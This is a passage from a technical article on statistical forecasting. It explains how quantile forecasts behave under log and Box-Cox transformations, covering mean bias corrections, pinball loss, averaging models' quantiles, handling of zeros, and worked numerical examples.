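This result does not require q to be correct, unlike the equivariance of true quantiles. If 94 of 100 outcomes fall at or below their 97.5% forecasts on the log scale, 94 also do in original units. A forecaster who wants to fix the shortfall should look at the log-scale model, where, for instance, the spread may be too small or the assumed tail too light. The counts also match within any subset of cases, such as the wet season, and on each side of an interval, so back-transformation preserves conditional calibration too.

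Tyralis and Papacharalampous show that a decreasing function turns the τ quantile into the 1 − τ quantile. For example, if the 10% quantile of a train's average speed over 100 kilometres is 50 kilometres per hour, the 90% quantile of its travel time is two hours. Capping the quantiles after exponentiating, or multiplying them by a correction, can change their coverage.

An interval keeps its coverage after back-transformation, but Petropoulos and colleagues note that an interval that is symmetric on the transformed scale is not symmetric in original units. For example, with a median of 100 and normal log errors with σ = 0.5, the central 95% interval runs from 38 to 266, which is 62 units below the median and 166 above.

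Back-transformation also changes sharpness, and it can reverse which of two forecasts is sharper. Suppose two forecasters both predict a median of 100 in one period and 1,000 in the next. On the log scale, the first forecaster's 95% intervals extend 0.2 either side of the median in the low period and 0.6 in the high period, while the second's extend 0.5 in both. The first forecaster's intervals are narrower on average in logs, with a mean width of 0.8 against 1.0. In original units, the first forecaster's intervals are 40 and 1,273 wide and the second's are 104 and 1,042, so the second's are narrower on average, at 573 against 657. Pinball loss also changes, because it depends on the size of each miss as well as its direction.

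### Why means need a correction

The mean does not survive exponentiation. The exponential curve bends upwards, so it lies on or above each of its tangent lines. If m is the mean of log Y, the tangent at m gives

exp(x) ≥ exp(m) × (1 + x − m)

for every x. Now average both sides over the distribution of log Y. The term x − m averages to zero, which leaves E(Y) ≥ exp(m). This is Jensen's inequality for the exponential function, and the two sides are equal only if Y never varies.

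When log Y is normal with mean m and variance σ², the mean of Y is exp(m) × exp(σ²/2). This is because multiplying the normal density of log Y by exp(x) gives exp(m + σ²/2) times another normal density, centred at m + σ², which integrates to 1. The mean of Y is therefore larger than exp(m) by a factor of 1.005 for σ = 0.1, 1.13 for σ = 0.5 and 1.65 for σ = 1.

Granger and Newbold (1976) showed how to forecast a transformed series for a very general class of transformations, assuming the untransformed series is Gaussian. Lütkepohl and Xu (2009), in *The Role of the Log Transformation in Forecasting Economic Variables*, restate their result for logs. Exponentiating the forecast of the logarithm gives what Granger and Newbold called the "naive" forecast. The forecast with the smallest mean squared error is the naive forecast multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ² is the variance of the log forecast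 error at the forecast horizon.

The correction is not always worth making. Lütkepohl and Xu simulated 10,000 short series whose logs had autoregressive growth rates and estimated σ² from each series, as a forecaster would have to. The corrected forecasts often had a slightly larger mean squared error than the naive ones. However, the simulated series had small error variances, like many economic series. With σ² = 0.001, the one-step correction raises the forecast by only 0.05%. For river flows with σ = 0.5, it would raise the forecast by 13%.

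The factor exp(σ²/2) also assumes normal errors. In 1983, Duan proposed the smearing estimate, which uses the observed residuals instead of that assumption. R Documentation's *transace {Hmisc}* describes the calculation as adding each residual to the prediction on the transformed scale, converting each sum back to original units, and averaging the results. For logs, this equals the naive forecast times a smearing factor, the average of the exponentiated residuals. With five residuals of −0.3, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.9, the smearing factor is 1.133, whereas the normal formula with the same variance of 0.208 gives 1.110. The smearing factor is higher because it reflects the skewness of the residuals.

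Duan called the method a "low-premium insurance policy" against wrong distributional assumptions. In an application to medical expenditure, it could outperform a parametric estimate even when the parametric assumption nearly held. Some volatility forecasters also use it.

Smearing assumes that the residuals come from the same distribution in every case. Deb (2010), in *Duan smearing for retransformation*, warns that the method is far from straightforward when the error variance differs between cases. Suppose log errors are normal with σ = 0.3 in calm periods and 0.7 in volatile ones, and the two kinds of period are equally common. The correct factors for the mean are 1.05 and 1.28, but smearing applies their average, 1.16, to both. The forecast mean is then 11% too high in calm periods and 9% too low in volatile ones. Deb recommends a generalised linear model with a log link, which models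 the logarithm of the mean, so exponentiating its output gives the mean directly.

Quantiles need none of this. *Smoothed GMM for quantile models* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2018) uses this difference between quantiles and means in a model of savers who maximise a quantile of their utility instead of its mean. The model requires the τ quantile of a product of three terms to equal 1: a discount factor, the return on savings and a power of consumption growth. By equivariance, the τ quantile of the product's logarithm is 0, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum that is easy to estimate. In the standard model, which sets the mean of the product to 1, taking logs leaves an approximation error.

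### What happens when the mean correction reaches the quantiles

Multiplying correct quantiles by exp(σ²/2) makes them all too high. On the log scale, this adds σ²/2, which is σ/2 standard deviations. If the log-scale errors are normal, the coverage of each quantile rises from Φ(z) to Φ(z + σ/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is the standard normal quantile at the stated level.

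| Stated level | Coverage, σ = 0.1 | Coverage, σ = 0.5 | Coverage, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.8% | 4.4% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 52.0% | 59.9% | 69.1% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| 97.5% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

With σ = 0.5, 60% of outcomes fall below the stated median and 98.6% fall below the stated 97.5% quantile. For a series with a median of 100, the 97.5% quantile rises from 266 to 302 in original units. The share of outcomes above the stated 99% quantile halves, from 1% to 0.5%.

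The usual check of interval coverage would hardly reveal the mistake. The stated 95% interval still covers 94.3% of outcomes, because having too many outcomes below it is nearly offset by having too few above it. A forecaster has to count the misses on each side separately, or check the median, to find the problem.

It is easy to apply the bias correction to quantiles by mistake, because popular software offers it. Petropoulos and colleagues mention that the R packages *forecast* and *fable* can both correct for bias after a Box-Cox transformation. This correction applies only to the mean. A lognormal mean lies above the median, at the 60% quantile when σ = 0.5, so a corrected point forecast should be visibly above the median on a chart. Correcting log-scale quantiles can be legitimate if the purpose is to repair their coverage, and one streamflow forecasting system subtracts such a correction.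 The size of that correction should be based on the observed coverage, not on Jensen's inequality.

### Pinball loss on logs has the same target

A forecaster who fits quantiles directly can minimise pinball loss on either scale. On the log scale, the loss for a forecast q and an outcome y, both in original units, is

τ × log(y/q) when y is at or above q, and (1 − τ) × log(q/y) when y is below q.

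Raising q by a small amount raises log q by about 1/q times that amount, so the two effects that balance at the best raw-scale forecast are both divided by q. This common factor cancels, and the average loss is still smallest when F(q) = τ. Any other smooth increasing transformation would replace 1/q with its own slope, which would also cancel.

Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) states that, under mild conditions, a score is consistent for the τ quantile if and only if it is pinball loss applied after a nondecreasing transformation. The log version is the member of this family that does not depend on units, since multiplying both the forecast q and the outcome y by 100 leaves log(y/q) unchanged.

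Expected pinball loss can also be finite on the log scale when it is infinite on the raw scale. The log-t forecast distribution has an infinite mean, so its expected raw-scale loss is infinite. The difference in raw-scale loss between two fixed forecasts still has a finite expectation, because it is never larger than the distance between the forecasts. A raw-scale fit can therefore find the right quantile even when its average loss does not converge.

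With squared error, by contrast, the target depends on the transformation. Tyralis and Papacharalampous drew 1,000 values from a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and σ = 1.2, and found the constant forecast t that minimised the average of (tᵃ − yᵃ)² for three powers a. The best constants were 1.51 for a = ½, 2.16 for a = 1 and 4.23 for a = 2, close to the theoretical targets of 1.43, 2.05 and 4.22. When they predicted Melbourne house prices from floor area, a higher power again gave higher predictions. With absolute error, which is twice the pinball loss at τ = 0.5, the target would have been the median for every power.

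Pinball loss provides this protection, but some other quantile regression methods do not. Many Bayesian methods fit quantiles by assuming a working error distribution whose τ quantile is zero. One such distribution, the asymmetric Laplace, has a likelihood equivalent to pinball loss. *A Bayesian scale-mixture power-asymmetric model for quantile regression* (2026) compares it with more flexible choices when the true errors follow some other distribution that does not depend on the predictors. All the methods recover the slopes, but only the asymmetric Laplace is sure to recover the intercept. With the others, a forecast labeled as the 97.5% quantile can settle at a different level, however much data the forecaster has. That level may also differ between the log and raw scales, because the errors have a different shape on each.

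### Different weights on the same mistakes

If the forecaster fits a single constant, minimising pinball loss gives the sample quantile on both scales. The two fits start to differ when one equation covers many different conditions and cannot match the quantile in all of them.

Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2004) prove in *Quantile Regression under Misspecification, with an Application to the U.S. Wage Structure* that in this case the quantile regression fit minimises the average of w × Δ², where Δ is the fitted quantile minus the true quantile Q for given predictor values. The weight w is an average of the outcome's density between the true and fitted quantiles, with more emphasis near the true one. When Δ is small, w is about half the density at Q.

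Expected pinball loss is flat at the true quantile Q and gets steeper further away. At a distance v above Q, its slope is F(Q + v) − τ, which is approximately the density f times v. Integrating the slope from 0 to Δ shows that a forecast Δ too high adds about f × Δ²/2 to the expected loss. Where outcomes are widely spread, the density is low, so it takes a larger error to add the same loss.

Taking logs changes both parts of this expression. The density of log Y at log Q is Q × f, and an error of Δ becomes approximately Δ/Q. The penalty is therefore

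½ × (Q × f) × (Δ/Q)² = ½ × f × Δ²/Q,

which is the raw-scale penalty divided by Q. Compared with a raw-scale fit, a log-scale fit gives a case with a quantile of 1,000 one tenth of the weight relative to a case with a quantile of 100.

Suppose a series is 100 on half of all days and 1,000 on the other half. The median for the next day is today's value, and the log errors are normal with σ = 0.2 after a low day and σ = 0.4 after a high day. The forecaster sets the 90% quantile to a fixed multiple of today's value, which is too simple because the relative spread differs between low and high days. Minimising expected pinball loss gives a multiple of 1.46 on the log scale and 1.64 on the raw scale.

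| | True | Log-scale loss | Raw-scale loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% quantile after a value of 100 | 129 | 146 | 164 |
| 90% quantile after a value of 1,000 | 1,670 | 1,462 | 1,636 |
| Coverage after a value of 100 | 90% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Coverage after a value of 1,000 | 90% | 82.9% | 89.1% |

The log-scale fit has the correct average coverage of 90%, but it is much too low on high days. The raw-scale fit is nearly right on high days, but it covers 94% overall because its equation has no constant term. The raw-scale fit is therefore preferable here for forecasting large values, and the log-scale fit for good coverage on a typical day. If the relative spread were smaller after high days, the raw-scale multiple would be lower than the log-scale one.

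The equation is the same in both fits, so all of the difference comes from the loss. The equation and the loss can also be separated in more complicated models, such as the Box-Cox model in *Quantile regression with generated dependent variable and covariates* (Bhattacharya, 2020), where the quantile is linear in the predictors on the transformed scale. Much of the literature uses equivariance to convert this line into a curve in original units, and minimises pinball loss there. For logs, the curve is exp(a + b × x). Bhattacharya's simpler alternative estimates the power λ once, then fits a straight line to the transformed values. Both approaches use the same family of curves, but the first weights errors on the raw scale and the second on the transformed scale.

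Estimating a separate λ for each quantile level is more flexible but harder to compute. Bhattacharya cites a study of 25 years of wage data in which λ seemed constant at all quantiles except the highest. A transformation that makes the relationship linear in the middle of a distribution may therefore not do so in the upper tail.

### Straight lines that become curves

In practice, forecasters usually change the equation along with the loss, and that can matter more, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. Suppose the true 97.5% quantile is 50 + 10x, and the data cover values of x from 1 to 5. A log-linear curve that passes through the true quantiles at both ends, 60 and 100, is

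60 × (100/60)^((x − 1)/4).

If the true quantile is a straight line in x, the log-linear curve gives 77 instead of 80 at x = 3, and few samples are large enough to reveal an error that small in the upper tail. The curve gives 189 instead of 150 at x = 10, and 679 instead of 250 at x = 20. If the true quantile is log-linear, the straight line is too low at x = 10, where it gives 150 instead of 189.

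If the predictor is also logged, the equation log q = a + b × log x corresponds to a power curve. The power curve through the same two points gives 125 at x = 10, which is now too low, so two log-scale models can err in opposite directions on the same data. When b = 1, the curve is a straight line and the quantile is a fixed multiple of x. A model that relates log sales to last year's log sales can therefore represent proportional growth exactly.

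Fitting on the log scale and on the raw scale gives the same quantiles when the predictors only sort cases into groups, such as days of the week, and the model gives each group its own quantile. Each fitted value is then a sample quantile of one group. The fits differ if the model adds the effects of several groupings, because effects that add on the log scale multiply in original units. Suppose the base quantile is 100, a holiday raises it by 50, and a promotion raises it by 100. For a promotion on a holiday, the additive model on the raw scale forecasts 250, while the log-linear model forecasts 100 × 1.5 × 2 = 300.

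### Estimation noise

Even a correctly specified model produces noisy estimates, and exponentiation enlarges upward errors more than downward ones. Suppose the estimate of a log quantile is normally distributed around the true value with variance s². By the lognormal mean formula, the exponentiated estimates average exp(s²/2) times the true quantile. This factor is 1.02 when s = 0.2 and 1.13 when s = 0.5. An unbiased raw-scale estimate would have no such excess, so the log-scale forecasts would be higher on average over many series.

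The noise tends to be largest for the most extreme quantiles. With normal log errors, the variance of an estimated log quantile is about σ² × (1 + z²/2)/n, where n is the number of observations. If σ = 0.5 and n is a little over 20, s is 0.2 for the 99% quantile and about 0.1 for the median.

Despite this excess, the forecasts cover too few outcomes. Take σ = 0.5, s = 0.2 and τ = 0.99, for which the average forecast is 2% too high. An outcome exceeds its forecast when its log error is larger than 0.5 × 2.33 plus the noise in the estimate. Combining the two sources of variation gives coverage of Φ(2.33 × 0.5/√(0.5² + 0.2²)), or 98.5%. Coverage falls short of 99% because estimates that are too low add more exceedances than equally large errors in the other direction remove. Dividing the forecasts by 1.02 to remove the bias would reduce coverage further, to 98.3%. Correct coverage requires raising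 the quantile, as the Bayesian forecast does when σ is uncertain.

### Averaging the quantiles of several models

Many forecasting systems average the quantiles of several models, and the result depends on the scale. Averaging in original units gives the arithmetic mean, while averaging the logs and exponentiating gives the geometric mean, which is never larger. If two models' 97.5% quantiles are 200 and 800, the arithmetic mean is 500 and the geometric mean is 400.

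The two averages are close when the models agree, which is more likely near the median than in the tail. The table compares them for two lognormal forecasts, each with a median of 100, one with σ = 0.3 and the other with σ = 0.7. The last column uses a third method, which averages the models' probabilities of falling at or below each value and then reads off the quantile.

| Level | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.7 | Average in original units | Average in logs | Average of probabilities |
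|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 147 | 245 | 196 | 190 | 188 |
| 99% | 201 | 510 | 355 | 320 | 421 |
| 99.9% | 253 | 870 | 561 | 469 | 750 |

The log average is exactly the lognormal forecast with σ = 0.5, the midpoint of the two spreads. The average in original units gives the wider forecast more influence as the quantile level rises. Neither is correct in general. If both models have normal log errors, and one spread is too large by as much as the other is too small, the log average gives the correct forecast. If each model is right half the time and there is no way to tell which one is right, averaging their probabilities gives the correct forecast. The other two averages are then slightly too high at the 90% level and much too low at 99% and 99.9%.

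Averaging the models' probabilities gives the same answer on every scale, because changing the scale does not change the probability of an event. Taking the median of their quantiles also gives the same answer if the number of models is odd. With an even number, the median is the average of the middle two quantiles, which depends on the scale.

### Which methods depend on the scale

Sample quantiles of past outcomes do not depend on the scale, apart from the small effect of interpolation, but quantiles of past forecast errors do. Suppose 97.5% of past errors were no larger than 50 units when forecasts were around 100. If the forecast is now 1,000, adding 50 gives an upper limit of 1,050, while a log-scale method would multiply by the same ratio, 1.5, and give 1,500.

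Whether a random forest gives the same quantiles on both scales depends on how it chooses its splits. A quantile forest weights each past case by how often it lands in the same final group, or leaf, as the new case, and then takes a weighted quantile of the past outcomes. For given weights, this quantile is the same on both scales after back-transformation. But as Gnecco, Terefe and Engelke (2022) explain in *Extremal Random Forests*, the original quantile forest takes its weights from trees that minimise squared error. Those trees split the data according to differences in the mean, and taking logs changes those differences and therefore the splits.

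Gnecco and colleagues illustrate the weakness with 2,000 simulated cases and 40 predictors. The spread of the outcome doubles when the first predictor is positive, but the mean is the same everywhere, so splits chosen by squared error cannot detect the change. For a positive series, a similar change in the spread of the logarithm can shift the mean in original units. If the median is always 100 but σ is 0.3 in some conditions and 0.7 in others, the mean of the logarithm is constant, while the mean of the series is 105 in the first case and 128 in the second. A raw-scale forest could use that difference to detect the change, although a few very large outcomes can also distort its splits.

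Gnecco and colleagues instead use generalised random forests, which grow trees to estimate quantiles. The trees are identical on the log and raw scales if the splitting rule considers only whether each outcome lies above or below certain quantiles, but not if it compares the size of the pinball loss.

Linear quantile regression depends on the scale through both its weights and its curves, and so does boosting, which builds a forecast by adding up many small trees. When boosting is fitted on the log scale, the sum of the trees becomes a product in original units, so if two predictors each double the quantile, together they quadruple it. On the raw scale, the model needs extra splits to represent the same interaction, and the upper tail may have too few cases to identify them.

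Penalised models add a term to the loss that discourages large coefficients, and its strength can depend on the units. Suppose a forecaster minimises pinball loss plus a fixed multiple of the squared slope. Recording prices in cents instead of euros multiplies the loss by 100 and the squared slope by 10,000, so the penalty becomes a hundred times stronger relative to the loss and flattens the fitted line. On the log scale, the change of units only shifts the intercept, so the forecast in euros stays the same if the intercept is not penalised.

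## Raw-scale quantile models, and the trouble with zeros

Raw-scale models can also represent a spread that grows with the level, and they accept zeros. Their weaknesses show up mostly at low values and in the far upper tail.

### A separate line at each level

Linear quantile regression is the raw-scale direct fit from the first section, with its own intercept and slope at each quantile level. In the earlier example, the median line was 10 + 0.8x and the 90% line was 10 + 1.2x, where x is yesterday's value. The forecaster fits the two lines separately, so they can cross. If sampling error lowers the intercept of the 90% line from 10 to 2, the lines cross at x = 20. If yesterday's value is 10, the median forecast is 18 and the 90% forecast is 14. No distribution has such quantiles, and *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) points out that they would imply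 negative probability densities.

*A Roof Over Risk* (2026), a study of Hungarian house prices, attributes crossing largely to scarce data, especially in time series. The simplest fix is to sort the forecasts after fitting, which here would swap 14 and 18. Other methods address crossing during the fit. *A Roof Over Risk* adds constraints that keep the quantiles in order on the data used for fitting. Ando, Hoshino and Tsay (2026), in *Quantile Vector Autoregression without Crossing*, rewrite an autoregression so that its curves stay in order at every level. Kohns and Szendrei (2025), in *Joint Quantile Shrinkage*, fit all levels together with a prior that pulls the coefficients of neighbouring levels towards each other. In the simulations of *Bayesian Quantile Deep Echo State Networks for Nonlinear Time Series* (2026), a joint fit greatly reduced crossing but did not rule it out.

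Pulling the levels together uses information from the 95% line, which has more data, to help estimate the 99% line. It can also shrink real differences in slope, which makes the upper quantiles too low after high values. For predictors whose slope is the same at every level, Bhattacharya instead estimates the slopes in a separate first step. This leaves fewer coefficients to vary between levels, and it improved the ordering of the quantiles in auction data.

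Linear quantile forecasts can also fall below zero. For example, a 5% line of −6 + 0.5x is negative whenever x is below 12. Replacing the negative forecasts with zero does not calibrate them, because 5% of outcomes should lie below the forecast and a strictly positive series never falls to zero or below.

Direct fits are short of data in the upper tail. *Factorisable Multitask Quantile Regression* (2015) cites simulations suggesting that the usual large-sample theory may be adequate once about 15 observations are expected beyond the quantile. That means 600 observations at the 97.5% level (50 years of monthly data), 1,500 at 99% and 15,000 at 99.9%. *Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji, 2016) reports that with fewer observations, formulas from extreme value theory describe the sampling error better than the normal approximation does. Taking logs does not ease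 the shortage for a direct fit, because the number of observations beyond the quantile stays the same.

### A centre and a spread

A location-scale model describes every quantile with two functions and one error distribution. The τ quantile is

m(x) + s(x) × z(τ),

where m(x) is the centre, s(x) is the spread, and z(τ) is the τ quantile of the standardised error. The forecaster can assume that the error is normal or estimate z(τ) from the data. Hong (2013), in *A quantile approach to the power transformed location–scale model*, does the latter in three steps, shown here without the power transformation.

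1. Fit m(x) by median regression.
2. Fit s(x) by a second median regression, of the absolute residuals on the predictors.
3. Choose the z(τ) that minimises the pinball loss when m(x) + s(x) × z(τ) is the forecast.

The quantiles cannot cross as long as s(x) is positive. A straight line for s(x) can turn negative at extreme values of x, and Hong's makeshift remedy is to substitute the smallest positive fitted spread. The model also estimates fewer numbers from the tail data than separate lines do. At the 97.5% level, only about 15 of 600 observations lie above the quantile, but they have to determine just one number, z(τ), because the rest of the data has already determined how the spread changes with x.

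Suppose m(x) = x, s(x) = 0.2x and z(0.975) = 2.5. The 97.5% quantile is then 1.5x, a fixed multiple of the level, as in a log-scale model with constant spread. The two models give the same quantile if the forecaster takes it from past ratios of outcome to level. If the forecaster instead assumes normal errors on each scale, the models differ in the far tail.

This simplification assumes that the standardised errors have the same shape everywhere. If a river's relative errors are nearly symmetric in summer and strongly skewed in winter, a single z(0.99) will be too high in summer and too low in winter. Lower quantiles can also still be negative. For example, with normal errors and a standard deviation of 60% of the centre, the 2.5% quantile is −0.18 times the centre.

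### A log link is not a log transformation

A positive distribution such as the gamma rules out negative quantiles. In a gamma model with a log link, the forecaster writes

Y = μ(x) × U, with log μ(x) = a + b × x,

where U follows a gamma distribution with mean 1. The log link makes the centre multiplicative, so a predictor that raises log μ by 0.1 raises the mean by 10.5% at any level. It does not make the errors lognormal. *Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement* (2023) stresses that multiplicative errors in general need not even be positive, so a model of this form can allow zeros.

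The table compares three distributions that all have the mean (113.3) and standard deviation (60.4) of the lognormal with a median of 100 and σ = 0.5.

| Level | Normal | Gamma | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 113 | 103 | 100 |
| 90% | 191 | 194 | 190 |
| 97.5% | 232 | 259 | 266 |
| 99% | 254 | 298 | 320 |
| 99.9% | 300 | 393 | 469 |

The gamma's quantiles are close to the lognormal's up to the 97.5% level and lower beyond it, because the gamma's tail decays exponentially, faster than the lognormal's. If the outcomes are lognormal, 1.4% of them exceed the gamma's 99% quantile and 0.31% exceed its 99.9% quantile, about three times the intended 0.1%.

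A gamma fit can still estimate the mean correctly when the errors are not gamma, if the equation for the mean is right. Benatia, Bellégo and Pape (2022) rely on this property in *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models*, and show that within a broad family of such estimators, only the gamma responds to small changes in the outcomes the way least squares on logs does. But the gamma quantiles can be wrong even when the mean is right. A forecaster can instead keep the fitted mean and multiply it by quantiles of the past ratios of outcome to fitted mean.

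A log link models the logarithm of the mean, while a log transformation models the mean of the logarithm, so their slopes can differ even in very large samples. Suppose log Y is normal with mean a + b × x and standard deviation σ, which rises from 0.3 at x = 0 to 0.7 at x = 1. The mean of the logarithm rises by b, but the logarithm of the mean rises by b + 0.2, because half the variance, σ²/2, grows from 0.045 to 0.245. Combining the slope from one model with the error distribution from the other will therefore misplace the whole forecast.

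For time series, Engle's multiplicative error models of 2002 let the mean μ depend on past values and multiply it by a non-negative error. *A Bayesian Semiparametric Vector Multiplicative Error Model* (2021) recommends them partly because they accept exact zeros without a small added constant. Adding such a constant could affect the results considerably. *Doubly Multiplicative Error Models with Long- and Short-run Components* (2020) combines the same kind of mean with gamma or lognormal errors. A lognormal error with log-scale variance V must have a log-scale mean of −V/2 to average 1, so a poor estimate of V also distorts the estimate of μ. With gamma errors, the estimate of μ does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

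Most simple gamma models keep the relative spread constant. *Generalized Autoregressive Moving Average Models with GARCH Errors* (2021) lets the shape of the gamma change over time, so the upper quantile can move away from the mean in volatile periods. A gamma distribution still gives no probability to an exact zero. If a tenth of outcomes are zero, the 5% quantile should be zero, but a gamma forecast of it will be positive.

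### How small values raise the upper tail

Values near zero inflate the estimate of σ, and a symmetric error distribution then widens the upper tail as well. If σ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the 97.5% quantile of a lognormal forecast goes from 2.7 to 4.8 times the median, even if no large value has changed.

A few very small values can greatly raise the upper quantiles of a forecast fitted on the log scale. Suppose 98% of outcomes are lognormal with a median of 100 and σ = 0.5, and a sticking gauge reads 1 the rest of the time. The logarithm of 1 is 4.6 below the logarithm of 100, which is more than nine standard deviations. A forecaster who fits a normal distribution to all the logs gets σ = 0.81 and a median of 91 instead of 100. The forecast 97.5% quantile is then 449, compared with a true value of 265. If the gauge sticks at 0.1 instead of 1, the forecast rises to 732, although the two faulty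 readings differ by less than 1% of a typical value in the original units.

The log transform causes the problem only in combination with a symmetric error distribution, which carries spread from one tail to the other. Fitting a constant 97.5% quantile directly on the log scale gives 265, because the fit depends only on the order of the observations. A forecaster who prefers to assume a distribution can estimate σ from the upper half of the data. For example, the distance in logs from the median to the 84% quantile, which is one standard deviation in a normal distribution, is 0.51 here. A large difference between this estimate and the ordinary standard deviation suggests that small values are strongly affecting the forecast upper tail.

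### Adding a constant

The log of zero is undefined, so anyone who takes logs has to decide how to handle exact zeros. Benatia and colleagues surveyed articles in the *American Economic Review* from 2016 to 2020 and found 48 that used logs or related methods and had zeros in their data. Of these, 48% added a constant, 35% used Poisson or negative binomial regression, 31% dropped the zeros and 15% used the inverse hyperbolic sine (some used more than one approach).

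The forecaster adds a constant a to each outcome, fits a normal distribution to log(y + a), and reports exp(m + σz) − a. The next table shows the results for the same series as before, except that the unusual 2% of outcomes are now exactly zero.

| Method, normal errors | 97.5% | 99% |
|---|---|---|
| log(y + 0.01) | 1,247 | 2,068 |
| log(y + 1) | 451 | 607 |
| log(y + 10) | 307 | 379 |
| log(y + 100) | 245 | 281 |
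| Square root, nothing added | 254 | 290 |
| No transformation | 232 | 255 |
| True quantile | 265 | 319 |

A tiny constant hardly changes the positive values, but it leaves the zeros furthest from the rest on the log scale and gives the worst forecast. As the constant grows, log(y + a) becomes nearly linear over the range of the data, and the forecast approaches the one with no transformation. Some constant between 10 and 100 gives the correct 97.5% quantile, but only because an inflated σ offsets a tail that is too light. The same constant may not work at another quantile level or on another series.

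Like asinh, the popular log(y + 1) depends on the units. Adding 1 to a price in cents is the same as adding 0.01 to the price in euros, so switching this series from euros to cents raises the 97.5% forecast from 451 to the equivalent of 1,247 euros. Chen and Roth (2022) prove in *Logs with zeros?* that if a treatment changes the share of zeros, a researcher can get an estimated average treatment effect of any size on log(1 + y) or asinh(y) by choosing the units. In half of the published studies they replicated, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimate by more than 100%. Their theorem covers causal effects, not forecasts, but both depend on the units for the same reason, which is that the units determine how far a zero lies from a positive value after the transformation.

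Benatia and colleagues avoid this dependence by adding a share of the fitted mean μ instead of a fixed number. They take the logarithm of (1 − λ)y + λμ, where λ is between 0 and 1, so the amount added scales with the data. They designed the method to estimate proportional effects. If a forecaster used it, the choice of λ would still affect the upper quantile.

For low counts, a square root may work better than a log. Lara-Ramírez, Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues modelled monthly cases of onchocerciasis (river blindness) in *Time Series Analysis of Onchocerciasis Data from Mexico* (2013). Annual cases fell from 3,197 in 1988 to 15 in 2010, so many of the later months had none. They compared the square root, the Anscombe transformation (a variant of the square root for counts) and the log after adding a constant below 1 to every value. They rejected replacing the zeros with 1, because each 1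 would count as a real case and the model could never forecast fewer than one.

The root-mean-square error was similar for the square root and Anscombe transformations, and much larger for the logarithm. This error measures the accuracy of point forecasts, so the study is evidence against using logs to forecast the centre of such a series, but it did not test the upper quantiles. The artificial example above suggests that logs could make upper-quantile forecasts worse too, but its positive values are lognormal and rarely small, unlike monthly case counts near elimination.

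A forecaster can also model the zeros separately. If p is the probability of a zero, the τ quantile is zero when τ is at or below p. Otherwise it is the quantile of the positive values at level (τ − p)/(1 − p). With p = 0.02, the 97.5% quantile of the whole series is the 97.45% quantile of the positive values, which a log-scale model can estimate without any added constant. This works well when zeros are a distinct event, such as a closed shop or a dry river bed, but values close to zero stay in the log-scale model and can still inflate σ.

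### Letting the data choose the scale

The software methods described earlier choose the Box-Cox power λ to stabilise the spread. Box-Cox quantile regression, which Powell introduced in 1991, chooses it to fit the quantile. The forecast is

(λ × (a + b × x) + 1)^(1/λ),

and the forecaster estimates λ, a and b separately at each level. The 99% quantile can then follow a curve close to exponential while the median follows a straight line.

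*A Note on Implementing Box-Cox Quantile Regression* (Fitzenberger, Wilke and Zhang, 2004) describes a two-step procedure due to Chamberlain and to Buchinsky (1995, *Quantile regression, Box-Cox transformation model, and the U.S. wage structure, 1963-1987*). For each candidate λ, the forecaster fits a linear quantile regression to the transformed values and converts the fit back to original units. The forecaster then keeps the λ with the smallest pinball loss in those units. Comparing losses on the transformed scale would be meaningless, because a very negative λ squeezes all large values together. At λ = −5, for example, 10 and 1,000 both become about 0.2, so the errors almost vanish whatever the predictors.

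The back-transformation fails when the expression in the outer brackets is not positive. In the simulations of Fitzenberger and colleagues, between 6% and 7% of observations violated this condition at some candidate λ, although none did at the true values. They leave those observations out of the second step but keep them in the first. With a true λ of 1.5, their estimates averaged 1.500 at sample sizes of both 100 and 1,000, but they tested only the median, and the data contain far less information about λ at the 99% quantile.

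Machado and Mata (2000), in *Box-Cox quantile regression and the distribution of firm sizes*, applied the method to Portuguese manufacturers in the 1980s. Industry characteristics shifted all the quantiles in the same direction, but shifted the highest ones much more. They firmly rejected a lognormal distribution for firm sizes as a whole, but found it reasonable for 1983 after accounting for industry characteristics. A histogram of the raw series can therefore be a poor guide to choosing a forecast's error distribution, because the right choice also depends on the predictors.

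Estimating λ separately at each level makes the quantiles more likely to cross. *Modelling firm-size distribution using box-cox heteroscedastic regression* (2006) analyses the same firms with a single λ and a variance that depends on the predictors. It reports that this simpler model compares favourably and keeps the quantiles in order. *Power transformation toward a linear regression quantile* (Mu and He, 2007) assumes that the quantile is linear after a power transformation, but provides a test of whether that form is adequate. The test is useful because no λ can make up for a missing predictor or a relationship that changes direction.

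Hong uses one λ for all quantile levels and a location-scale model on the transformed scale. The first step fits a median regression for each candidate λ and picks the λ with the best fit. Hong's formula compares these fits in transformed units, but a forecaster should compare them in original units, for the reason Fitzenberger and colleagues give. The remaining steps estimate the spread and z(τ) as before.

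In one of Hong's simulations, the square root of the outcome was linear in x, with normal errors whose spread grew in proportion to x. Hong compared three models over 400 samples. One estimated λ and the slopes separately at each quantile level, one used the same λ and slopes at every level, and one was the location-scale model.

| Observations and measure | Separate λ and slopes | Single λ and slopes | Location-scale |
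|---|---|---|---|
| 120: coverage of 90% interval, all x | 90.3% | 90.0% | 88.5% |
| 120: coverage of 90% interval, lowest third of x | 93.5% | 100% | 84.7% |
| 120: coverage of 90% interval, highest third of x | 90.5% | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| 120: above the 95% quantile, highest third of x | 9.0% | 13.4% | 5.3% |
| 600: above the 95% quantile, highest third of x | 6.8% | 14.2% | 5.1% |

The model with a single set of slopes has perfect coverage overall but the worst coverage where the outcomes are largest. A transformation chosen from the median does not guarantee a constant spread, and more data do not fix this, though they help the separate fits, which have more to estimate. The location-scale model did worst in a different simulation, where the spread grew with the square of x, so the model's straight line for s(x) was wrong. With 120 observations, its 90% interval covered only 73.7% of outcomes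 in the lowest third.

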